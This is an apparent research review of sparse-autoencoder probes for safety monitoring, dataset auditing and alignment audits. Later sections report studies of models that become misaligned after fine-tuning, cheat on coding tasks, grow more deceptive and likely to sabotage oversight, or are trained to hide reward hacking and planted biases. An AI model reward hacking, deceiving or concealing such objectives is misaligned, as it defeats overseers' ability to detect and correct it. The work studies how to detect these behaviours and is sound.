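Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on several other sets. On the synthetic test sets, classifiers that used max-pooled features did about as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On the set labelled "human", raw activations worked slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. For a smaller model, reading only the last token worked better on this set than max-pooling.

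They suspect that the classifier trained on max-pooled features overfitted to the synthetic data. Pooling over a whole prompt gives the classifier roughly 100 times as many active features as using only the last token, so the input is no longer very sparse. The synthetic prompts also contained spurious correlations, including one between academic formatting and harmlessness.

The result most favourable to features came from a test set that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or re-encoded in formats such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, meaning that they wrongly ranked about 1 in 25 and 1 in 10 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, respectively. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. When a student's question about the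 long-term complications of pneumonia was put into text-message shorthand, the raw-activation classifier's output changed, while the feature classifier correctly classified both versions as harmless.

This is encouraging evidence about changes of format, but the translated prompts were still synthetic. Features had no advantage when the data changed from synthetic to human writing, which is the change a monitor for real users has to handle. Both results come from one task, and the baseline used max-pooling or the last token rather than attention pooling, which later proved stronger.

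When features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by also giving the classifier a prediction based on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Unexpectedly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as the others. This may be because the L1 penalty makes feature values too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual.

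### Flipped labels, few examples and unbalanced classes

Across their 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%. For the first two conditions, they again let a simulated practitioner choose a probe by validation score. With flipped labels, the validation labels would also be wrong, so they compared logistic regression on raw activations with a single SAE probe, which used 128 of about 16,000 features. They tested both on correct labels.

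SAE probes did not improve average performance at any dataset size, class balance or rate of flipped labels. The practitioner chose them on as many as 40 datasets in some conditions, but with very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAEs. The SAE probe was better on many individual datasets with flipped labels, but nobody would have known in advance which ones. The researchers repeated these three tests on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no benefit.

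An early write-up of the work, on about 60 datasets, was much more positive. An SAE probe beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the labels were flipped, and on more than 60% when a larger share were flipped. In a later post, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, wrote that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

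That explanation doesn't fully account for the label-noise result, because the baseline was logistic regression both times. Between the two versions, the SAE went from about a million features to 16,000, the number of datasets nearly doubled, and the summary changed from a count of wins to an average difference. A count gives a tiny win the same weight as a large loss. The larger study is better evidence about what to expect on a new task, but it doesn't rule out that a different SAE would perform better with noisy labels.

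In one grammar dataset, some of the original labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature was more accurate than a probe on raw activations. The calculation predicts this kind of protection against label errors when the right feature exists.

### Results from GPT-4o and toxic text

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI obtained better results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o activations and used it to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Probes on 1,000 max-pooled features generally beat probes on the raw activation at the last token, except on film reviews with little training data, where the last token probably contained most of the relevant information. For harassment, probes on as few as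 10 features were competitive when training data were plentiful.

The benefit was less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. For both harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token probes with the same score on data like the training data. The SAE probes generalised especially poorly from English to other languages.

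A method that didn't use an SAE was more dependable. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the model's activation just before it answered. This "prompted probing" needed the fewest examples, and in all four cases it generalised at least as well as an ordinary last-token probe. It takes more computation, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

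Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also reduced the training data, to as little as 5%, in a test of toxic-text detection in five languages. Their SAE classifiers still performed well across this range. Classifiers trained on English were somewhat less accurate on the other languages, and did worse than classifiers trained on each language separately. As in the OpenAI study, the raw-activation baseline used only the last token's activations.

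### Personal data in real messages

The strongest positive result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire carried out the study with its customer Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability services. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Training on real messages would have exposed customers' personal data, so the developers used synthetic messages in English and Japanese instead.

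A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, and a classifier labels each token as one of the four types of personal data or none. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese web text, then tried several classifiers on both the features and the raw activations. A random forest worked best on the features and XGBoost worked best on the raw activations; both methods combine many decision trees. The study also included attention probes and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

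SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages. Attention probes did better than the raw-activation probes but worse than the SAE probes. The fine-tuned DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Rakuten still deployed the SAE probe. Goodfire argues that once the small model is running, developers can add more probes at almost no extra cost, whereas fine-tuned models need further training or a separate model for each new task.

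Asking Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. This shows the value of using activations, but not whether the SAE helped, because the comparison doesn't include a probe on raw activations.

Goodfire also corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels. The SAE probes generally outperformed raw-activation probes, even on English text, where the raw-activation probes had done at least as well when the labels were correct.

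### Why the studies disagree

The Rakuten project and the 113-dataset comparison differ in almost every part of their design.

| | 113 datasets | Rakuten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Text classified | a whole prompt, from its last token | each token |
| Language | English, with a few translated tests | English and Japanese |
| SAE training text | mainly English | English and Japanese |
| SAE features per number in the activation | about 5 in the label-noise test | 8 |
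| Corrupted labels | "yes" and "no" swapped | one type of personal data marked as another |
| Classifier in the label-noise test | logistic regression | random forest, with one exception |

The last two rows show that Goodfire's label-noise result is weaker than it looks. Flipping half of a set of yes-or-no labels removes all the information, but with four types of personal data, the correct type will still be the most common label for each kind of item when half the labels are wrong, if the errors are spread evenly. The corrupted labels also never marked personal data as harmless text, so the classifier could still learn where personal data began and ended.

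The choice of a random forest matters because each step in a decision tree compares one number with a threshold, which suits individual SAE features better than individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues had found that decision trees worked better on features than on raw activations, but that both did worse than logistic regression. A label-noise test without logistic regression on raw activations therefore omits the most important baseline.

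The result on real messages is harder to dismiss because Goodfire tried several classifiers on raw activations and tuned the attention probes extensively. Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the SAE's success: a larger change between training and test data, a smaller SAE, classification of individual tokens, and Japanese text. The SAE's size is the least convincing reason, because Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE that was even smaller relative to the activation and found that size hardly affected their results.

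The other reasons are more plausible. Names and phone numbers are common in web text and take up only a few tokens, so an SAE is likely to have features for them. A concept such as harmful intent is more diffuse. The SAE was also trained on Japanese text, whereas the "living room" feature that was inactive on French came from an SAE trained mostly on English. The Anthropic classifiers that did well on translated prompts used an SAE trained on extra biology text, so its training data also included plenty of relevant material. The training text can't explain everything, because OpenAI trained its SAE on a sample of GPT-4o's own training data and the probes still generalised poorly from English to other languages.

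No study has varied these choices one at a time. Until one does, the Rakuten result is good evidence that an SAE can help detect a concrete concept that its training text covers well, but much weaker evidence about SAE probes in general.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) addressed spurious correlations more directly. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmless requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in data an AI agent will read). Fomin first tested classifiers in the usual way, on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Fomin then trained them on all the datasets except one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

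On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. The other three models with both measurements had similar or larger drops. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any pattern that identified one of these datasets also predicted the label. Accuracy also fell on unseen data, by 1 to 25 percentage points, for the four datasets that had both kinds of prompt and an official test split.

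The problem remained with SAE features. On unseen datasets, the SAE probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.838, well below the raw-activation probe. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE features and 89.1% from raw activations. An SAE can make both the true signal and spurious patterns easier to use.

The gap between the probes varied by dataset and model, however. At the standard threshold, the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 held-out sets (Fomin merged one very small dataset into a larger one). Its average accuracy was lower, but almost three-quarters of the difference came from a single dataset of prompt injections, on which it scored 26% and the raw-activation probe scored 63%. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had the higher average accuracy, at 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the raw one. On Llama 3.3 70B the two were close, at 81.2% for the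 SAE probe and 83.0% for the raw one. A developer can't assume that the best probe on one model will also be the best on another.

Fomin also looked for features that worked only because of a particular dataset. A feature's retention is the lowest value of *w*′/*w* over all the datasets, where *w* is the feature's weight in the full classifier and *w*′ is its weight when one dataset is left out. A retention near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share on Llama rose from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

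Removing the shortcuts hardly helped. On Llama, the AUROC changed by 0.001 because other features replaced them. On Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points. Standard methods for training across several sources did not close the gap either. One method removed the directions that best identified the datasets, but this lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about attacks.

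### Learning from a handful of real cases

Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a developer has only a few confirmed examples but many harmless ones. If *n*₊ is the number of positive examples and *n*₋ the number of negative ones, the variance of the estimated difference between their averages is proportional to 1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Increasing the negative examples to 1,750 reduces it to just over 0.2, about as much as collecting five more examples of each kind would. Adding more negative examples beyond that makes almost no difference.

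Tyagi and Heimersheim measured the benefit of extra negative examples when probes had 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, using all the available negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for detecting spam emails and 0.055 for detecting dishonest answers. The extra negative emails helped the spam probes less on text messages, where the AUROC rose by only 0.012 and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.031.

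They also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling the real examples would have. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell on average, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another.

SAE probes were an exception and kept improving even with 20 times as many positive examples. This fits the Rakuten result, in which SAE probes generalised best from synthetic to real messages. However, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested only on spam, which language models recognise easily. A model may be much worse at generating varied examples of a kind of deception that people have seen only twice.

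## Finding errors and unexpected patterns in datasets

SAE features can help a classifier use a spurious pattern, but they also help a person notice it. Three teams building detectors found faults in their own data this way. Other researchers have since used the same approach to study how any two groups of texts differ.

### Comparing two groups of texts

The procedure needs texts in two groups, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and an SAE.

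1. Run every text through the language model and the SAE, and record each feature's value.
2. For each feature, subtract its average in one group from its average in the other, and rank the features by the size of the difference.
3. Read the texts on which the top features are most active. Automatic descriptions are a useful start, but some are wrong.
4. State in words what those texts share, for example "the harmless prompts are more often questions".
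5. Check that statement without the SAE, for example by counting question marks.

The first two steps also select features for an SAE probe. Here, a person reads the selected features instead of passing them to a classifier.

The last step is to measure how much a pattern matters. If a yes-or-no property occurs in a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₀ of the other, a detector using only that property would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/2. For example, if 40% of the harmless prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are, a detector based only on question marks would score 0.70 without any information about harm.

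Checking also guards against coincidence, since some of an SAE's thousands of features will differ between the groups by chance. A researcher who wants a general conclusion should test it on texts that were not used to form it.

The features can come from a different model than the one the developer plans to monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that the patterns are in the data, so a developer could inspect a training set with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs before training a detector on a larger model.

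### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues found label errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from an SAE with about a million features, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that activated this feature but were labelled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical.

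To check the labels, they had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random sentences. The models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native English speakers found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been stricter than most people, and the true error rate could be well below 25%.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the panel's verdicts. Overall, the single feature, a probe on 128 features and logistic regression on raw activations were all about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences the panel considered mislabelled, the single feature did best and logistic regression did much worse than the other two. Label errors could affect thousands of weights in logistic regression, but only the choice of feature and its threshold in the single-feature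 classifier.

Together, these results imply that the feature is a good way to choose sentences for rechecking, but that replacing the labels with its output would add as many errors as it removed. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the original labels are 75% accurate. A classifier that is also 75% accurate overall and is right on, say, 60% of the mislabelled sentences must be wrong on 20% of the correctly labelled ones.

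### Patterns that give away the label

Kantamneni and colleagues found a different problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A single feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, and their probes read the activation at this last token. A detector that relied on this difference could fail if someone added a space to the end of an AI text.

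In another of their datasets, the task was to identify headlines published during the Obama administration. The best single feature, with an AUROC of 0.782, responded to strings of numbers.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector trained on this data could have learned to treat a question as a sign of safety. They doubt that they would have noticed this pattern with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. Before comparing their probes, they removed formatting differences between the sets, including whether a prompt ended in brackets.

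Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in the synthetic prompts they used to train classifiers for biological weapons. A feature for academic formatting had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. After the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic test sets but stayed about the same on the set labelled "human", as one would expect if the pattern came from how the synthetic prompts were made. The pattern skewed both the classifier that used features and the one that used raw activations.

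### Generating hypotheses from labelled text

The same comparison can help explain the label itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) applied it to three labels: which of two headlines for an article attracted more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to.

Their SAEs have between 288 and 4,096 features and are trained on the dataset being studied. Each input is a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents a whole text, instead of an activation for each token. A regression with an L1 penalty predicts the label from the features, and the researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features have nonzero weights. For each of these features, GPT-4o compares texts where it is strongly active with texts where it is weakly active and proposes three descriptions. The researchers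 keep the description that best matches the feature's behaviour. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then marks whether each of the 20 descriptions applies to each held-out text. A final regression tests whether each description predicts the label when the other 19 are included, with a significance threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

They compared the method with three others. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the label through a narrow layer and has a language model name the neurons in that layer. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by similarity. HypoGeniC shows a language model some labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. The table shows how many of 20 hypotheses were significant for each dataset, and the cost of analysing the speeches.

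| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. An earlier study of the same headlines produced five hypotheses, which together predicted the winning headline with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new hypotheses raised this to 0.70.

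Movva and colleagues also ran tests with known answers. In one, the label was positive if a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*. The topics recovered by the SAE method matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. On a similar test with congressional bills, the SAE method scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65.

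Some of the 45 hypotheses overlap. Of the 15 about restaurant reviews, six are versions of a complaint about staff or service, which looks like feature splitting again.

A significant hypothesis can also have a dull explanation. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both houses and, as the majority party, managed the schedule, so the phrase probably indicates who was in power rather than what Republicans believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to such cases by letting the researcher name other variables to account for when selecting features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of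 hypotheses.

Cues specific to one dataset are a particular risk when researchers turn hypotheses into detectors. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this approach to find signs of AI-written text and reports that they make strong classifiers. The full stops in the ChatGPT dataset would also have made a strong classifier, so each cue needs testing on text from other sources.

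Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a hypothesis can lose when a language model puts a feature into words. Let *S* be the difference in the average label between texts with and without a property, where the label lies between 0 and 1. For features active on few texts, the *S* of the description and the *S* of the feature differ by at most about

1 − min(precision, recall)

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature. In practice, this guarantee is too loose to be of much use. In one of their experiments, the best of ten descriptions typically had an F1 score of 0.79, so the smaller of its precision and recall was at most 0.79 and the possible loss at least 0.21. Only one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had an effect larger than that. The evidence for the hypotheses comes from the test on held-out texts.

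The researchers also measured how much predictive information was lost at each step. For headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the embeddings with SAE features, which lowered the AUROC by 0.08. The features themselves therefore lacked some of the information that predicts clicks. For reviews, most of the loss came from turning features into words, and for speeches, most of it came from keeping only 20 features.

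### Examining preference data

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two replies to a prompt. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to examine seven such datasets. They subtracted the embedding of one reply in each pair from that of the other and trained a small SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 features, about four of which were active for each pair. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected a reply's chance of being chosen, after accounting for the reply's length.

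The largest effect highlighted in LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' replies, was a dislike of refusals. A reply that refused was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning reply often contained toxic material. In HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Developers often combine such datasets, so a model may be trained on contradictory preferences about safety. Less predictably, in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win.

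Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena and trained on the corrected data. This raised the score on a safety benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. That improvement is better evidence of a useful discovery than a plausible description would be.

The features miss a fair amount of what predicts people's choices. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, so they achieved about two-thirds of that model's improvement over guessing. In a separate check, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, but four random inactive features matched 33.3%, so the standard for a match was lenient. The effects are also correlations, so people who voted against a refusal may have disliked something else about the reply. This matters less for training than for social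 science, because a model can learn the correlation whatever its cause.

*SAFER* (2025) examines preference data through a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to score replies. It ranks the reward model's SAE features by how much their activity differs between chosen and rejected replies. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and *SAFER* keeps only those with the top rating. Its experiments use these features to choose which data to corrupt or clean. The rating step makes the list easier to use but narrows the search, since it would probably discard a feature for question marks.

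### Whether simpler methods find the same things

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs excel at discovery, but most of the discoveries in faulty datasets began as by-products of other work and were not initially compared with another method. Kantamneni and colleagues later tried logistic regression on raw activations. It also picked out CoLA sentences labelled "grammatical", most of which were ungrammatical. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues expect that the same technique would have worked on their data.

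These repeats were easier than the original searches because the researchers already knew what was wrong. In both cases, their first clue had come from an SAE feature. None of these studies ran the fairer test of giving the same faulty datasets to people with SAEs and people with only probes, then counting the problems each group found.

The SAE's clearest remaining advantage is that it can show several separate patterns at once. Suppose harmless prompts are more likely than harmful ones to be questions, to end in brackets and to concern cooking. A linear probe combines all three patterns into one direction, and the texts that score highest on it may show only the strongest. To see the next one, a researcher might have to correct the first in the data and retrain the probe. An SAE can show all three as separate features if it has learned them.

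The website Neuronpedia also publishes feature descriptions and example texts for many public SAEs, so a researcher can start reading straight away. To interpret a probe, a researcher first has to run it over a large collection of text and work out what the highest-scoring passages have in common. The published descriptions save this work, but their absence doesn't mean that the probe lacks the information.

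The evidence is better for hypothesis generation, where the original study was designed to include a comparison with other methods. Peng and colleagues report that selecting numbers directly from the text embeddings, without an SAE, gave worse hypotheses. However, the competing methods relied on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, and HypoGeniC's language model could consider only a few examples at a time. Current models can read far more text and reason about it better, so the gap in quality may have narrowed.

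*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that the cost of analysis by language models alone makes it difficult to scale. Checking 1,000 candidate properties on 100,000 texts with a language model takes 100 million judgements, while an SAE computes all its features for a text in one pass. A simplified version of the SAE method, which generated one description per feature and did not check its quality, cost slightly less than BERTopic, which is also cheap. On the congressional speeches, the simplified method produced 14 significant hypotheses for $0.15, while BERTopic produced 10 for $0.19.

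## Finding unexpected behaviour in a model

Researchers can compare two models much as they compare two groups of texts, by running the same texts through both models and looking for features that are more active in one than in the other. This is one way to conduct an alignment audit, an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour that nobody specified beforehand. Auditors can also question the model, read its training data and watch it work. SAE features are therefore worth using only if they help auditors find problems that they would miss or find more slowly with these simpler methods.

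### Ranking, testing and reading features

An auditor with only one model can run general prompts through it and list the most active features. Most will reflect ordinary things, such as the prompt's topic or language, and the auditor has to guess which are out of place. Having an earlier version of the model makes this easier, because the auditor can ignore features that are equally active in both.

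Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used such a comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to find out why fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) had changed a model's behaviour so much. They ran a set of prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, and ranked the features by how much their average value had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top features, kept only the features that changed the behaviour in question, and read the texts that activated them.

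Steering adds *s*·*d*ᵢ to every activation at the chosen layer, where *d*ᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and *s* is the strength. A feature passes the test if a positive *s* produces the behaviour in the original model and a negative *s* reduces it in the fine-tuned one. This distinguishes a feature that helps cause the behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. Steering too strongly can make a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues chose strengths at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

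### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

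They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a sample of GPT-4o's original training text, without labels for misalignment. They then ranked the features by their average increase in activation in nine misaligned models on 44 test questions. After steering GPT-4o with the top 1,000, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

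Of the ten selected features, the toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. An auditor who read the list from the top would have started with nine weaker leads.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways. Versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that were rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which provides some independent support for this explanation.

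A single persona doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature.

### A warning sign before the test fails

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This is partly because Wang and colleagues chose the feature by looking for ones that increased in nine of those misaligned models. A better test used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones.

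| | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad examples sufficient for misaligned answers | 75% | 25% |
| Share at which the toxic persona feature had clearly increased | 5% | 5% |

The feature therefore responded to about 300 bad examples, when the standard test still gave a misalignment score of 0%. But the models trained on 5% bad data never failed that test, and the ones that did were separate models trained on more bad data. The increase is good evidence of a problem in the training data, but it would be an early sign of misbehaviour only if the 5% models also behave badly in situations that the 44 questions don't cover.

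Another experiment suggests that this can happen. Wang and colleagues examined a model trained to cheat on coding problems. It also scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The researchers acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and could use a language model to grade it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably one of the largest changes inside the model.

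Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with the fine-tuning data in place of the test questions, so that the search depended less on knowing the misbehaviour in advance. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor who knew nothing about the misbehaviour could have read those 100 descriptions in an afternoon and might well have become suspicious. But the steering test needs a behaviour to measure, and the researchers don't know how well it would work without one. They also report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, though this was their experience of the project, not a controlled comparison.

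### Comparing models with a crosscoder

One SAE can work for both the original and the fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning was brief, because most of their internal representations remain similar. After longer training, the SAE may reconstruct the new model's activations badly and lack features for whatever the training added. Wang and colleagues suggest that a crosscoder may be necessary in such cases.

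A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of features from two models at once. Let *x* be the original model's activation for a token and *y* the new model's activation for the same token. Each feature has one value *f*ᵢ but two decoder directions, *d*ᵢ for the original model and *e*ᵢ for the new one:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

*ŷ* = *c*′ + *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂ + …

With an L1 penalty, training reduces the average of

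‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ(*f*₁(‖*d*₁‖ + ‖*e*₁‖) + *f*₂(‖*d*₂‖ + ‖*e*₂‖) + …)

The auditor then compares the lengths of the two directions. If they are similar, both models appear to have the feature. If *d*ᵢ has a length near zero and *e*ᵢ is long, the feature appears to be new, which makes it a good candidate for what the training changed.

The L1 penalty can make an old concept look new. It lowers a feature's best value by λ/2, as in a single SAE, but does so in each model separately. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a concept has strength 1 in the new model and 0.08 in the original. The feature's best value is then 0.9 in the new model and zero in the original, because 0.08 − 0.1 is negative. The crosscoder therefore shows the concept as exclusive to the new model, although training only strengthened it.

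A concept that hasn't changed can also appear as two features, one for each model. A shared feature with value *f* and directions *d* and *e* incurs a penalty of λ*f*(‖*d*‖ + ‖*e*‖). Two separate features with the same value and directions incur λ*f*‖*d*‖ + λ*f*‖*e*‖, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and the auditor may conclude that one concept disappeared and another replaced it.

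A TopK crosscoder should reduce both problems. It doesn't shrink the values, and splitting a shared feature into two would use two of the *k* places instead of one. With any design, an auditor can train a linear probe for a supposedly new concept on the original model's activations. If the probe works, the concept was already present in that model.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and others try to find out what it is. Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model's objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend, and they had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it.

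The game shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide its objective. It is weaker evidence for SAEs, because semantic search of the training data also worked well. Semantic search finds documents whose meaning is close to a query, even if they use different words, and doesn't need the model's activations. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised, and that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks. But auditors can search only the data they have access to, which seriously limits anyone outside the company that trained the model.

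Marks also thinks that finding unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Marks sees most of the value in fixing known problems when no available data isolates them. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Without using labelled examples of gender, Marks and colleagues removed this dependence by finding the classifier's gender-related features and switching them off. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since developers who put that much effort into interpretability could instead create the missing data.

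### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single game with four teams can't establish which tools are best, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

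The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. They planted the behaviour by training on either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving that way. When asked, many of the resulting models readily gave answers that revealed the behaviour. To prevent this, the researchers collected those answers, had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts, and trained on the rewritten answers. In the stricter method, they also penalised the original answers.

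The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model, for 896 runs per tool.

Some of the tools are black-box and use only the target's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the target's activations. The researchers also made versions of three black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers.

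| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without helper | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | describes conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
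| Honesty steering | adds an "honesty" direction to the target's activations | 22.3% |

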